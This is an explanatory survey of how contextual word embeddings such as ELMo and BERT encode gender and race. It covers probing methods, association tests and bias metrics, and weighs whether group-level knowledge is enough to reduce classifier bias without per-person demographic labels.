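# Demographic information in contextual word embeddings and what it means for bias mitigation

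## Word embeddings, demographic groups and the argument to be tested

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. Programs that sort, search or write text compute with these vectors. The vectors are learned from large collections of human writing, and along with the meanings of words they carry traces of the gender, race, dialect or age of the people who wrote the text and the people it describes. Those traces can affect how a system built on the vectors behaves. For instance, a program that matches online biographies to occupations may miss more of the women in an occupation than of the men. Many methods for reducing such bias require the developer to know which group each person belongs to, and developers often don't know this. Other methods require the developer only to state which groups matter, and use the language model's own vectors to link those groups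 to individual texts. These methods rest on the inference that, since the model already encodes the groups, knowing what the groups are should be enough to reduce the bias.

### Static and contextual embeddings

The older kind of embedding gives each word in a vocabulary one vector. Word2vec and GloVe, two widely used techniques, learn these vectors from which words appear near each other in text, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. In *Tracing the Evolution of Word Embedding Techniques in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of 149 papers, Nguyen, Sai and Nguyen (2026) class such embeddings as static because the same word always maps to the same vector.

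GloVe gives each word a single vector, which is a weakness when a word has several senses. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) looked up the nearest neighbours of "play" among GloVe vectors and found mostly words related to its sporting sense, such as "game", "players" and "football". Their model, ELMo, computes a vector for each word from the entire sentence. With ELMo, "play" in a sentence about Broadway was nearest to "play" in a sentence about actors and their roles, while "play" in a baseball report was nearest to another sporting use.

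Vectors of this second kind are called contextual embeddings. GloVe gives "doctor" the same vector in "The doctor said she would call" and "The doctor said he would call". BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced at Google, computes a new vector for each sentence. It starts from a fixed vector for "doctor", adds information about the word's position, and passes the result through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from the words on both sides, including the pronoun. The smaller version of BERT has twelve layers and produces a final vector of 768 numbers. The two final vectors for "doctor" differ only because of the pronoun, since the sentences are otherwise the same.

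GPT-2, an early model that generates text from left to right, computes each vector from the current word and the words before it. Its two vectors for "doctor" are therefore identical, because the pronoun comes later in the sentence. The vectors differ only from the pronoun onwards, so anyone looking for gender in such a model has to use vectors from that part of the text.

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much context contributes to a word's vector. He collected the vectors of the same word in many sentences and calculated how much of their variation a single fixed vector could explain. Across the layers of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, the average was below 5 per cent. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the most context-dependent vectors. So a trait of the person in a text could, in principle, affect the vectors of words that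 have nothing to do with that trait.

*Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) distinguishes four generations of embeddings, from word2vec through BERT and dedicated sentence encoders to vectors taken from large language models. According to Nguyen and colleagues, embeddings have gone from being a research product to being a component of larger systems. The term "contextual embedding" now also covers the hidden states of large language models, which are the intermediate vectors these models compute before producing their output.

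### From vectors to decisions

A classifier assigns a text to one of several classes, such as occupations. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, write such a system as c(h(x)), where an encoder h turns the text x into a vector and a classifier c turns the vector into a decision. With BERT, the vector usually comes from a special marker at the start of the text, whose representation draws on all the words that follow. The classifier can be very simple, with one list of weights per class. It multiplies the vector by each list to get a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks the class with the highest probability. Devlin and colleagues got leading results on a wide range of tasks with just one added output layer.

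Training adjusts the weights to make the right answer more probable. The developer can train only the top layer, as in the biography experiments of *Null It Out* (2020), or adjust the encoder too, which practitioners call fine-tuning. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2024) fine-tune the encoder in *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information*. Fine-tuning changes the vectors, so an off-the-shelf BERT may encode different information about a group than the same model does after a developer has trained it to sort biographies.

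The top layer's only input is the vector. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that if the vector does not predict a person's group, the decision does not depend on the group either. This is why so many researchers working on bias try to change the vectors.

### What a developer may know about the groups

A demographic attribute is a trait, such as gender, race, age or origin, used to sort people into groups. It is a protected attribute when decisions should not depend on it. In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) describe a dataset as a list of triples (x, y, z), where x is the text, y the correct answer to the task and z the group. The value of z for a given text is its per-text label. This label may describe the person the text is about, as with a biography, or the person who wrote it, as with a tweet.

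Most real datasets have no values in the z column. Group membership is sensitive information, and Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023) note in *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* that obtaining it at scale is often difficult and sometimes infeasible. Annotation by hand costs money. Orgad and Belinkov point out that existing labels often leave out nonbinary gender and combinations such as gender with race. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) observe in *What's in a Name?* that the law may also restrict the use of protected attributes in employment and education, even for reducing bias.

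A developer with an empty z column may still know which values it would contain. This group-level knowledge varies in detail. The least detailed form is a list of groups, such as women and men. Iskander and colleagues add descriptions, such as "This biography is about a woman". They had ChatGPT write ten pairs of these sentences for each task and used the same sentences for the whole dataset. Shao and colleagues use each group's share of the population. For an attribute with two values, the developer might know that 40 per cent of the biographies are about women without knowing which ones.

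A person's name falls outside this definition because it is attached to one text. It is a proxy, an observable stand-in for the unrecorded attribute. Romanov and colleagues used static embeddings of people's names as proxies when training an occupation classifier, and used race and gender labels only for evaluation. Orgad and Belinkov's method does not even require the developer to know which groups exist.

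### Two collections of text

Research on mitigating bias without demographic labels still needs labelled data to evaluate the results. Iskander and colleagues, Orgad and Belinkov, and *Null It Out* all use the same two English-language sources.

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, built the first by searching sixteen crawls of the public web for lines that begin with a name, followed by "is a" and the title of an occupation. They obtained 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, with a median length of 72 tokens (words or pieces of words). The first sentence of each biography states the occupation. The researchers take the correct answer from that sentence and remove it, and the task is to predict the occupation from the remaining text. A nurse's remaining text might mention her university, her year of graduation and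 her experience with patient support.

The gender labels come from the pronouns. Because people usually write such biographies themselves, in the third person, De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the pronoun as a likely self-identification, while acknowledging that a binary scheme erases people who do not fit it. They also prepared a "scrubbed" version without first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms". Recovering gender from the full version may show little more than that the encoder distinguishes "she" from "he", so the scrubbed version is a harder test of what embeddings encode.

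The second source comes from a study of African American English on Twitter, *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). Twitter held little information about its users, and many of their names were obviously not real, so the researchers used location instead. They matched 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users to US Census areas of typically 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged the racial and ethnic make-up of the areas each user had tweeted from. A statistical model then combined these averages with the words in the tweets to estimate how closely each user's language aligned with each demographic category.

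Elazar and Goldberg turned this material into a sentiment classification task by selecting tweets with positive or negative emojis, using the emojis as labels, and deleting them from the text. They used African American English and Standard American English as proxies for Black and white authors, and kept only tweets for which the model's confidence in the dialect exceeded 80 per cent. Their main training set held 166,000 tweets, with equal numbers for each dialect and each sentiment. Researchers can also unbalance the data on purpose. In one condition of *Null It Out*, 70 per cent of the happy tweets and 30 per cent of the sad ones are in African American English, so a classifier can predict sentiment partly from dialect.

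Dialect is a loose proxy for race. Blodgett and colleagues state that not all African Americans speak the dialect and that not all its speakers are African American. The race label is also somewhat circular because it was derived from the words of the tweets as well as the author's location, though later papers often mention only the location. Elazar and Goldberg call the data an extreme case for this reason. A model that predicts "race" from these tweets is predicting dialect, partly because of how the labels were made.

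### The true positive rate gap

To compare how a classifier treats two groups, De-Arteaga and colleagues use the true positive rate: among people of a given group who really belong to a class, the share whom the classifier assigns to that class. For a group g and a class y,

TPR(g, y) = P[Ŷ = y | G = g, Y = y]

Gap(g, y) = TPR(g, y) − TPR(~g, y)

Here Y is the true class, Ŷ is the predicted class, G is the person's group and ~g is the other group. Suppose a classifier recognises 84 of 100 male surgeons and 71 of 100 female surgeons. The gap is 0.84 − 0.71 = 0.13 in favour of men. The calculation leaves out nurses whom the classifier mistakes for surgeons. The measure is closely related to equal opportunity, a notion of fairness that requires people who belong in a class to have the same chance of being placed there whatever their group.

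Romanov and colleagues combine the gaps for the 28 occupations into a single score by taking their root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared gap. If a classifier had only two occupations, with gaps of 0.13 and 0.03, the score would be √((0.13² + 0.03²) / 2) = √0.0089, or about 0.094. The plain average would be 0.08. They chose the root mean square because it gives more weight to large gaps. Squaring also stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out. Gaps of 0.13 in favour of men and 0.13 in favour of women average to zero, but their root mean square is 0.13. Some papers multiply the score by 100, so 0.094 appears as 9.4.

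A gap of this size has practical consequences if recruiters use the classifier to find candidates, because a lower true positive rate for women reduces their share further where they are already a minority. In the test portion of the biographies, women made up 14.6 per cent of surgeons. One simple classifier correctly identified 71 per cent of the male surgeons and 54.5 per cent of the female surgeons, so women made up 11.6 per cent of those it identified. The gap does not measure overall quality, because a classifier that fails both groups equally often has a gap of zero. Researchers therefore report accuracy alongside it.

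### The argument

The case for reducing bias without per-text labels has three premises.

1. Contextual embeddings encode group membership.
2. Group-level knowledge alone is enough to locate that information in the embeddings.
3. Acting on the located information makes the system's decisions fairer.

If all three hold, group-level knowledge is enough to reduce bias. DAFair, the method of Iskander and colleagues, follows this pattern closely. They build on earlier findings that language models capture demographic information. They run sentences describing each group through the encoder and use the resulting vectors as reference points. Fine-tuning then penalizes placing a biography closer to one group's reference point than to the other's, without using the gender of any individual biography. Finally, they compare the true positive rate gap with that of an untreated model.

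Evidence for the first premise comes mainly from probes, small classifiers that researchers train to predict an attribute from a model's vectors. This evidence is stronger when the text does not state the attribute outright. Each attribute also needs its own evidence, since success with binary gender in biographies is little reason to expect success with age in tweets.

The second premise could fail even where the first holds. A probe finds the group information because researchers train it on labelled examples, often thousands of them. A description or a population share provides no such examples, and texts differ in many ways besides the group of their subject. A method that searches biographies for two clusters of about the right size might separate medical occupations from the rest instead of women from men. The relevant evidence therefore comes from checking what a method finds without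 labels against the true labels, which the researchers have held back. Shao and colleagues do this by running their procedure a second time with the correct pairing of texts and groups, so that the difference between the two runs shows how much the results suffer when the pairing is unknown.

Testing the third premise requires measuring the gap in the system's decisions before and after treatment, along with its accuracy. A probe cannot replace this measurement, because the top layer may give little weight to information that the vector contains. It also helps to include a control, as Orgad and Belinkov did by training a version of their system with random labels in place of the meaningful signal. This let them check that any improvement did not come merely from disturbing the training.

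The conclusion that group-level knowledge suffices can be read in two ways. In the weaker reading, it suffices if using it shrinks the gap at all compared with an untreated model. In the stronger reading, using it must shrink the gap about as much as per-text labels would, so testing this requires a comparison with methods that had those labels.

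## What it means for an embedding to encode a group

Researchers who write that an embedding "encodes" gender or race may mean any of three things. The first is recoverability, which means that a classifier can predict people's group from the vectors better than chance. The second is geometric, which means that the groups' vectors differ along some direction. The third is association, which means that the vector for a group's name, such as "Mexican", lies near the vectors for good or bad words. The first premise of the argument concerns recoverability, but much of the best-known evidence of bias in embeddings concerns association.

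An artificial example shows that recoverability, a difference in group averages, and association need not occur together. Suppose an encoder turns each biography into two numbers. The first is close to 1 for women and −1 for men. The second measures how favourable the text is and has the same average for both groups. Gender is then recoverable, and the group averages differ on the first number, but neither group is more closely linked to praise. Now suppose instead that half the women are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while half the men are at (1, −1) and half at (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them, but checking whether the two numbers have the same sign identifies everyone's gender correctly. Association can also occur alone. The word "Mexican" may lie near negative words even if nobody could identify Mexican authors from the vectors of texts that never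 mention nationality.

The term "demographic awareness" refers to whether a person's group can be recovered from an embedding. In *Demographic-Aware Language Model Fine-tuning as a Bias Mitigation Technique*, Garimella, Mihalcea and Amarnath (2022) instead use "demographic-aware" to describe the choice of training text. They found that fine-tuning BERT on text by historically disadvantaged groups could reduce its social biases. Choosing this text requires knowing the writers' groups, but a model trained on it does not necessarily reveal a person's group any better or worse than another model.

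### Probes

To train a probe, researchers run labelled texts through an encoder and fit the probe to the resulting vectors without changing the encoder's weights. They then score the probe on texts left out of training. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) calls it an information leak when a probe predicts a protected attribute better than a random baseline.

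The simplest probe is linear. It computes one score per group from a vector h, using Ah + b. With two groups, this gives a flat boundary through the space of vectors. A nonlinear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron, computes W₂g(W₁h), where g replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the boundary bend, so the probe could separate the four clusters in the example above. A linear probe has an advantage for studying bias because the top layer of an occupation classifier is often linear too. If the probe succeeds, the group information is in a form that layer could use.

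A probe's majority baseline is the accuracy it would reach by always guessing the largest group, which can be well above 50 per cent. In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) probed language models for the gender and age of authors. Men wrote 75 per cent of the texts in one of their sources, Facebook posts by members of Congress, so always answering "man" would be right 75 per cent of the time. A probe with 76 per cent accuracy barely improves on that rule. Researchers can also make the groups equal in size before training the probe. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports a second set of probes trained this way, because few participants in its conversation data were nonbinary, Muslim, Black or widowed.

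A probe's score applies to one vector, and a model computes many. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) describes tests on language models that summarise health records. Training designed to hide the patient's recorded gender made it harder to recover from the last token's vector, but probes still recovered it from the average of all the token vectors with an accuracy of 0.995 to 0.997, where chance was 0.50.

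Low probe scores also need careful interpretation. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) measures probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random text from one group higher than a random text from the other. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe reaches 1. Linear probes scored about 1 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but between 0.55 and 0.75 on more realistic text, where most sentences mention no demographic attribute.

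Their formula accounts for the drop. Let α be the share of texts that contain a marker of the group, s the distance between the groups relative to the spread within each, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The best AUC a probe can achieve is then

AUC(α) = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

If three texts in ten have a marker, and s is so large that both Φ terms are practically 1, the result is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755. The last term comes from pairs in which neither text has a marker, where the probe can only guess. The formula assumes that unmarked text contains no information about the group, which is disputed for biographies without names and pronouns. Hai and Li also show that the smallest detectable share of marked texts is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so detecting half that share requires four times as many texts. A score near chance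 on a hundred sentences may mean only that the sample was too small.

### What the probe learns by itself

A high score may overstate what the encoder has learned, because the probe also learns from its labels. If the vectors preserve the words of a biography almost perfectly, a strong probe trained on thousands of labelled biographies could learn that "sorority" goes with women even if the encoder had never connected that word with gender. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses nothing about its input, an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. This matters for the second premise because a method without per-text labels cannot learn such connections from labels, so it needs the encoder to have made them already.

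Hewitt and Liang use a control task to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45, and the word kept that label in every sentence. The encoder's training can't help with random labels, so the probe has to memorise them. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. On ELMo's vectors, a multilayer perceptron scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the control, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 per cent, a selectivity of 26 points. The linear probe's accuracy on the real task is better evidence about ELMo because that probe is less able to memorise labels.

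*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this control task. In real sentences "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas in the control task its label never changes. The best way to solve the task is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess the most frequent label for unfamiliar words, which is not how real language works. The design is also hard to apply to demographic attributes. A biography has a single label for the whole text and does not reappear in the test set, so random labels for biographies would give the probe nothing useful to memorise. For tweets, a closer equivalent would be to give each author a random label and include tweets by the same authors in both the training and test data.

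Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Imagine that Alice knows everyone's group, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label yᵢ for vector xᵢ a probability p(yᵢ | xᵢ), the total cost in bits is

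L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

In the version called online coding, Alice sends the first batch of labels without a probe. Alice and the receiver then train the same probe on that batch, use it to compress the next batch, retrain it on everything sent so far, and repeat. A probe that can learn from few examples starts saving bits early.

If 1,000 texts each belong to one of two groups, encoding their labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. Suppose a probe does no better than chance until it has seen 100 labels, and then gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9. Each later label takes 0.152 bits, so the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If the probe needs 800 labels to reach the same level, the total is about 830 bits, even though the final accuracy is the same.

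Voita and Titov compared accuracy with description length on ELMo's lowest layer, where the vectors do not yet depend on context. Accuracy was higher for Hewitt and Liang's random labels than for the real parts of speech, at 96.3 against 93.7 per cent. The real labels had the shorter description length, as they should, at 173 kilobits against 302. Lauscher et al. and Basu Roy Chowdhury et al. both apply description length to demographic attributes. It suits the present argument better than accuracy does, because mitigation without per-text labels is the extreme case of having few labels.

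Another check is to compare a probe with what the wording alone gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, sets a floor, the score obtainable from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, the score obtainable from the full input. The result is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied a baseline computed from the input text alone to four earlier probing studies, one of which had found that language models represent their users' demographics. Some of the four claims held, but the text largely explained others. If the wording alone accounts for a probe's score, the attribute can still be recovered from the vectors, and a classifier could use it. But the score is not evidence that the model has inferred anything beyond what a simple word-based classifier could find.

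### Directions and distances

Researchers usually find a direction by averaging the vectors of each group and subtracting one average from the other. Projecting a new text's vector onto that direction gives a number that should tend to be higher for one of the groups. With more than two groups, one direction may not be enough, so researchers look for a subspace spanned by several. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports that information about race and ethnicity is spread across many internal units of language models, and that the models differ in how much they emphasise geography, language, culture or history.

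Two collections of texts almost never have identical average embeddings, so one can nearly always compute a direction between them. Its usefulness depends on the distance between the averages relative to the spread within each group, which Hai and Li's formula calls s. When every text has a marker, the best AUC is Φ(s/√2), or 0.76 for s = 1 and 0.92 for s = 2. For sentences with explicit markers, Hai and Li measured s values of roughly 8 to 40. Separation is nearly perfect throughout that range, so the AUC is a poor measure of the actual distance.

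A direction can also depend on the sentences used to find it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. Two directions from the same wording, computed on different tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. Directions from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. Noël did not study gender or race, but DAFair and similar methods also locate groups using sentences that someone has to write. A direction based on "This biography is about a woman" may partly reflect the phrasing, which is a good reason to use several descriptions of each group, as Iskander and colleagues do.

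### Association and the RNSB score

Some researchers measure bias by how close the words for different groups are to pleasant and unpleasant words. In *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, Sweeney and Najafian (2019) introduced Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), a measure designed to compare more than two groups at once and to relate more clearly to what a classifier would do with the vectors.

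Sweeney and Najafian start with a standard list of positive and negative words and train a logistic regression to predict from a word's embedding x whether the word is negative. The prediction is f(x) = σ(w·x), where w is a list of weights and σ converts any number into a probability. Training minimises the prediction errors plus a penalty, λ‖w‖², that keeps the weights small. They then give the classifier the embeddings of identity terms, such as nationalities or religions. These words should be neutral, so the researchers attribute any differences between the predictions to the embeddings. This assumes that the list of sentiment words is unbiased.

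For t identity terms k₁ to kₜ, they divide each predicted probability by the total, which gives a distribution P. They compare it with the uniform distribution U, in which every term has a share of 1/t:

Pᵢ = f(kᵢ) / Σⱼ f(kⱼ)

RNSB = KL(P ‖ U) = Σ Pᵢ ln(t × Pᵢ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The score is zero when all the terms have equal shares. If three terms have shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the score is 0.2 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.9 + 0.5 ln 1.5, which is −0.102 − 0.032 + 0.203, or about 0.069.

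Sweeney and Najafian compared GloVe and word2vec with ConceptNet. ConceptNet's embeddings draw on a mixture of curated sources, and earlier work had found them less biased.

| Identity terms | GloVe | word2vec | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| National origin | 0.6225 | 0.1945 | 0.0102 |
| Religion | 0.3692 | 0.1026 | 0.0291 |

They describe ConceptNet's bias as an order of magnitude lower than that of the other two. This is true for national origin, but for religion the word2vec score is only about 3.5 times ConceptNet's.

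Dividing by the total removes the overall level of negativity. Predicted probabilities of 0.16, 0.24 and 0.40 give shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and so do probabilities of 0.36, 0.54 and 0.90. Both sets score 0.069, although the classifier rates every group as much more negative in the second. If it gave each nationality a 95 per cent probability of being a negative word, the RNSB would be zero. It therefore helps to look at the raw probabilities too. The highest possible score is ln t, where t is the number of terms, so scores from lists of different lengths are not directly comparable.

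This experiment used three sets of embeddings, all static. It shows that the fixed vectors for group names carry sentiment, but does not by itself show that contextual embeddings encode groups. Its inputs were also single words that name a group, whereas the first premise concerns texts whose author or subject belongs to one.

### Association tests on contextual models

Work on contextual models has mostly started from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), an imitation of a psychological test of people's implicit associations. It uses two sets of names or group words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant words A and unpleasant words B. For each name w, it computes the average cosine similarity to the words in A minus the average similarity to those in B:

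s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

The effect size is the average of s over X minus its average over Y, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the names. If European American names average 0.15, African American names average 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the effect size is 1.3. To test for significance, researchers reassign the names to the two sets in many ways and count how often the resulting difference in averages exceeds the original one.

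*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to whole sentences by putting each word into a bland sentence, such as "This is Katie", and comparing the sentence vectors. Taken at face value, the results for names and pleasantness showed much less bias in BERT than in GloVe. GloVe had an effect size of 1.41 for single words, while BERT's was −0.11 for words and 0.05 for sentences, neither significant.

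Other results made May and colleagues doubt the test. Gender should relate similarly to maths versus art and to science versus art, but in BERT's sentence vectors the association was highly significant for maths (p = 10⁻⁵) and not significant for science (p = 0.14). The single-word version did not even find significantly more positive associations for flowers than for insects in BERT. They suggest that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for such models and warn that the test can detect bias but cannot establish its absence.

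The choice of vector was another possible explanation. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, used the same kind of sentences but took the vector of the name or group word instead of the sentence vector. Across their tests, which included both kinds of vector, 58 per cent of the associations were significant for GloVe, 48 per cent for the smaller BERT, 33 per cent for the larger BERT and 8 per cent for ELMo. All six contextual models had a larger share of significant results for race than for gender, with 58 and 32 per cent respectively for the smaller BERT. Of the 93 cases in which at least one of the two vectors showed a significant effect, 34 showed it only in the word vector and 24 only in the sentence vector. Testing only one kind of vector would therefore have missed at least a quarter of the effects. Zhao and colleagues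 had by then also reported gender bias in ELMo's word vectors.

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, measured bias from BERT's predictions instead of comparing vectors. BERT is trained largely to fill in hidden words, so they had it fill in the first word of "___ is a programmer". To correct for how common "he" is in such sentences, they divided its probability by its probability when "programmer" was hidden too, then took the logarithm. The bias score is this figure for "he" minus the same figure for "she". For example, if revealing the word "programmer" raises the probability of "he" from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers that of "she" from 0.25 to 0.1, the score is ln 1.2 − ln 0.4, or about 1.1.

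WEAT found none of five associations significant in BERT, while the new score found all five significant, including those between gender and career, maths and science. Kurita and colleagues also replaced many of the original names with common words such as "he", "women" and "black", so the results are not strictly comparable. Their score also does not always reflect a favourable or unfavourable view, since BERT linked 80.0 per cent of positive traits and 78.9 per cent of negative traits more strongly to "he" than to "she". Still, the result is good evidence that BERT had learned associations that WEAT missed.

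### Whose group, and how the text reveals it

A probe for "gender" may predict the gender of any of several people. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used dialogue data whose labels distinguish the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the speaker. If a man writes to his father about his sister, the person spoken about is a woman and the other two are men. Recovering one of these genders from an embedding is no evidence that the others can be recovered. Texts also reveal a group in different ways, and four cases need separate treatment.

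The easiest case is a pronoun, such as "She" in "She graduated in 2009", which explicitly marks the subject's gender. If the vector preserves this information, a classifier can use it to treat women differently. But, as with the unscrubbed biographies, recovering gender from the vector is weak evidence that the encoder would associate a text with a group when the text has no explicit marker.

An occupation can suggest a gender without stating it. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' test data, women make up 14.6 per cent of surgeons, so a probe that labels every surgeon a man is right 85.4 per cent of the time without using any information about the individual. To find out whether the vectors encode more about gender than the occupation suggests, researchers have to compare men and women within the same occupation.

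Hobbies and languages can signal demographic groups in a similar way. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of hiring, removed names from résumés and inserted cultural cues. Language models then identified gender with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.911 to 0.980, and ethnicity with scores of 0.925 to 0.997. Without the language cues, the score for ethnicity fell to 0.130. The researchers chose the cues to signal particular groups, so the high scores show that the models recognise these signals. Identifying gender and ethnicity could be much harder on ordinary résumés, where many people's hobbies do not fit the pattern.

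An author's dialect or style is independent of whom the text is about. A tweet about the weather may contain features of African American English and mention nobody. A probe may again recover the feature instead of the group. *It's How You Ask* (2026) used 1,034 prompts, each in two versions, one in a style associated with women and one in a style associated with men. Probes on a small Llama model distinguished the styles with an accuracy above 0.975, but the gender of the name at the end of the prompt with an accuracy of at most 0.717. A probe trained on style would probably classify a man who writes in the style associated with women as a woman. Dialect also makes it harder to use methods that rely on descriptions of groups, because a sentence in standard English stating that an author is Black contains none of the features that distinguish the tweets, and its vector may not lie near theirs.

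The author's topic is often the loosest of these links. People of different ages or genders may tend to write about different subjects, and a probe can use this even if they write about each subject in the same way. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, probes on the conversation histories of Gemma and Llama models beat the random and majority baselines in some of the later layers for nearly all attributes, but their performance was low. A probe trained on such conversations may also fail when everyone discusses the same thing, such as a complaint to the same bank.

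## Evidence that contextual embeddings encode gender

Researchers have studied gender more than any other attribute, and it is convenient to study in English. Replacing "he" with "she" in a sentence changes the person's gender but none of the other words, so any change in those words' vectors comes from the swap. The first such studies examined ELMo, and later ones examined BERT. Both models are now old, but researchers use the same methods on newer ones.

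### Three experiments on ELMo

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, first examined the One Billion Word Benchmark, the corpus used to train ELMo. It contained 5.3 million male pronouns and 1.6 million female ones. They also counted how often pronouns occurred with occupation words, which they grouped by gender stereotype.

| | Stereotypically male occupations | Stereotypically female occupations |
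|---|---|---|
| Male pronouns | 170,000 | 81,000 |
| Female pronouns | 33,000 | 36,000 |

Male pronouns were more than twice as common as female ones even alongside stereotypically female occupations, but the female share was higher there (31 per cent) than alongside stereotypically male occupations (16 per cent). ELMo's training text therefore had both a general skew towards men and a link between gender and occupation.

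In their second experiment, Zhao and colleagues made gender-swapped copies of 400 sentences that each contained at least one gendered word. They then subtracted the vector of the occupation word in one version from its vector in the other. Static embeddings would give differences of zero, but ELMo gave nonzero differences. To look for a pattern in them, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

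Two gender directions stood out in ELMo's embeddings, whereas earlier work had found only one in GloVe. The first separated sentences about men from sentences about women. The second separated "lawyer" and "developer" from "cashier" and "nurse". ELMo thus seems to represent the gender stated in a sentence separately from the gender associated with an occupation, so a male secretary could be on the male side of the first direction and the female side of the second. This interpretation is based on a plot of a few example sentences.

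Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, found a single dominant direction in the same model. They compared the vectors of gendered words, such as "he" and "she", in otherwise identical sentences, not the vectors of occupation words. The number of gender directions therefore depends on which words are compared. A direction that separates "he" from "she" may capture only part of the gender information in an occupation word's vector.

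In their third experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a probe to test whether ELMo's vector for an occupation word encodes the gender of a pronoun in the same sentence. For example, the vector for "engineer" in "the engineer went back to her home" might encode that the engineer is a woman. The probe was a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, a classifier that can learn a curved boundary. They trained it on 539 sentences and tested it on 62, adding a gender-swapped copy of each. It identified the gender correctly in 95.1 per cent of the male sentences and 80.6 per cent of the female ones. Chance is 50 per cent, so ELMo clearly carries gender over from the pronoun to the vector for the occupation word.

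Zhao and colleagues also conclude that ELMo represents men's gender more accurately than women's, but the evidence for this is weaker. With 62 test sentences per gender, the percentages correspond to about 59 and 50 correct answers. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for 50 out of 62 runs from about 69 to 89 per cent. A probe biased towards predicting "male" will also get more men right and more women wrong even if the vectors represent both equally well. Shifting its boundary would raise one figure and lower the other. The average of the two, about 88 per cent, is more reliable.

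Basta and colleagues studied words that have no grammatical gender but are strongly associated with women, such as "bridal" and "diet", or with men, such as "cigar" and "teammates". A classifier trained on ELMo's vectors for 1,000 of these words sorted another 4,000 by gender with an average accuracy of 85.6 per cent. When an algorithm divided 1,000 of the words into two clusters without any labels, the clusters matched the genders only 70.1 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for ordinary static embeddings. Both clustering tests used the same list of words, although some may have been missing from the text that Basta and colleagues used. ELMo's vectors therefore contained the gender associations, but gender was not the most obvious way to divide them in two.

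### From embeddings to coreference errors

Zhao and colleagues then examined a system for coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. Their test set, WinoBias, contains sentences such as "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake", where "she" refers to the secretary. Half the sentences fit the stereotype of the occupation and half go against it. In the harder part of the test, only the meaning of the sentence identifies the right person.

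On those harder sentences, the system with ELMo had an F1 score of 79.1 when the answer fitted the stereotype and 49.5 when it did not, a gap of 29.6 points. An earlier system with GloVe scored 76.0 and 49.4, a gap of 26.6. The paper's introduction wrongly describes the disparity with ELMo as "nearly 30% higher" than with GloVe. The ELMo gap is nearly 30 points, which is 3 points, or about 11 per cent, larger than GloVe's. On the easier sentences, where grammar reveals the answer, the gap was smaller with ELMo, at 7.1 points against 13.5. The experiment is good evidence that a system using ELMo can be strongly biased, but the mixed results and the differences in the systems' design make it weak evidence that ELMo increased the bias.

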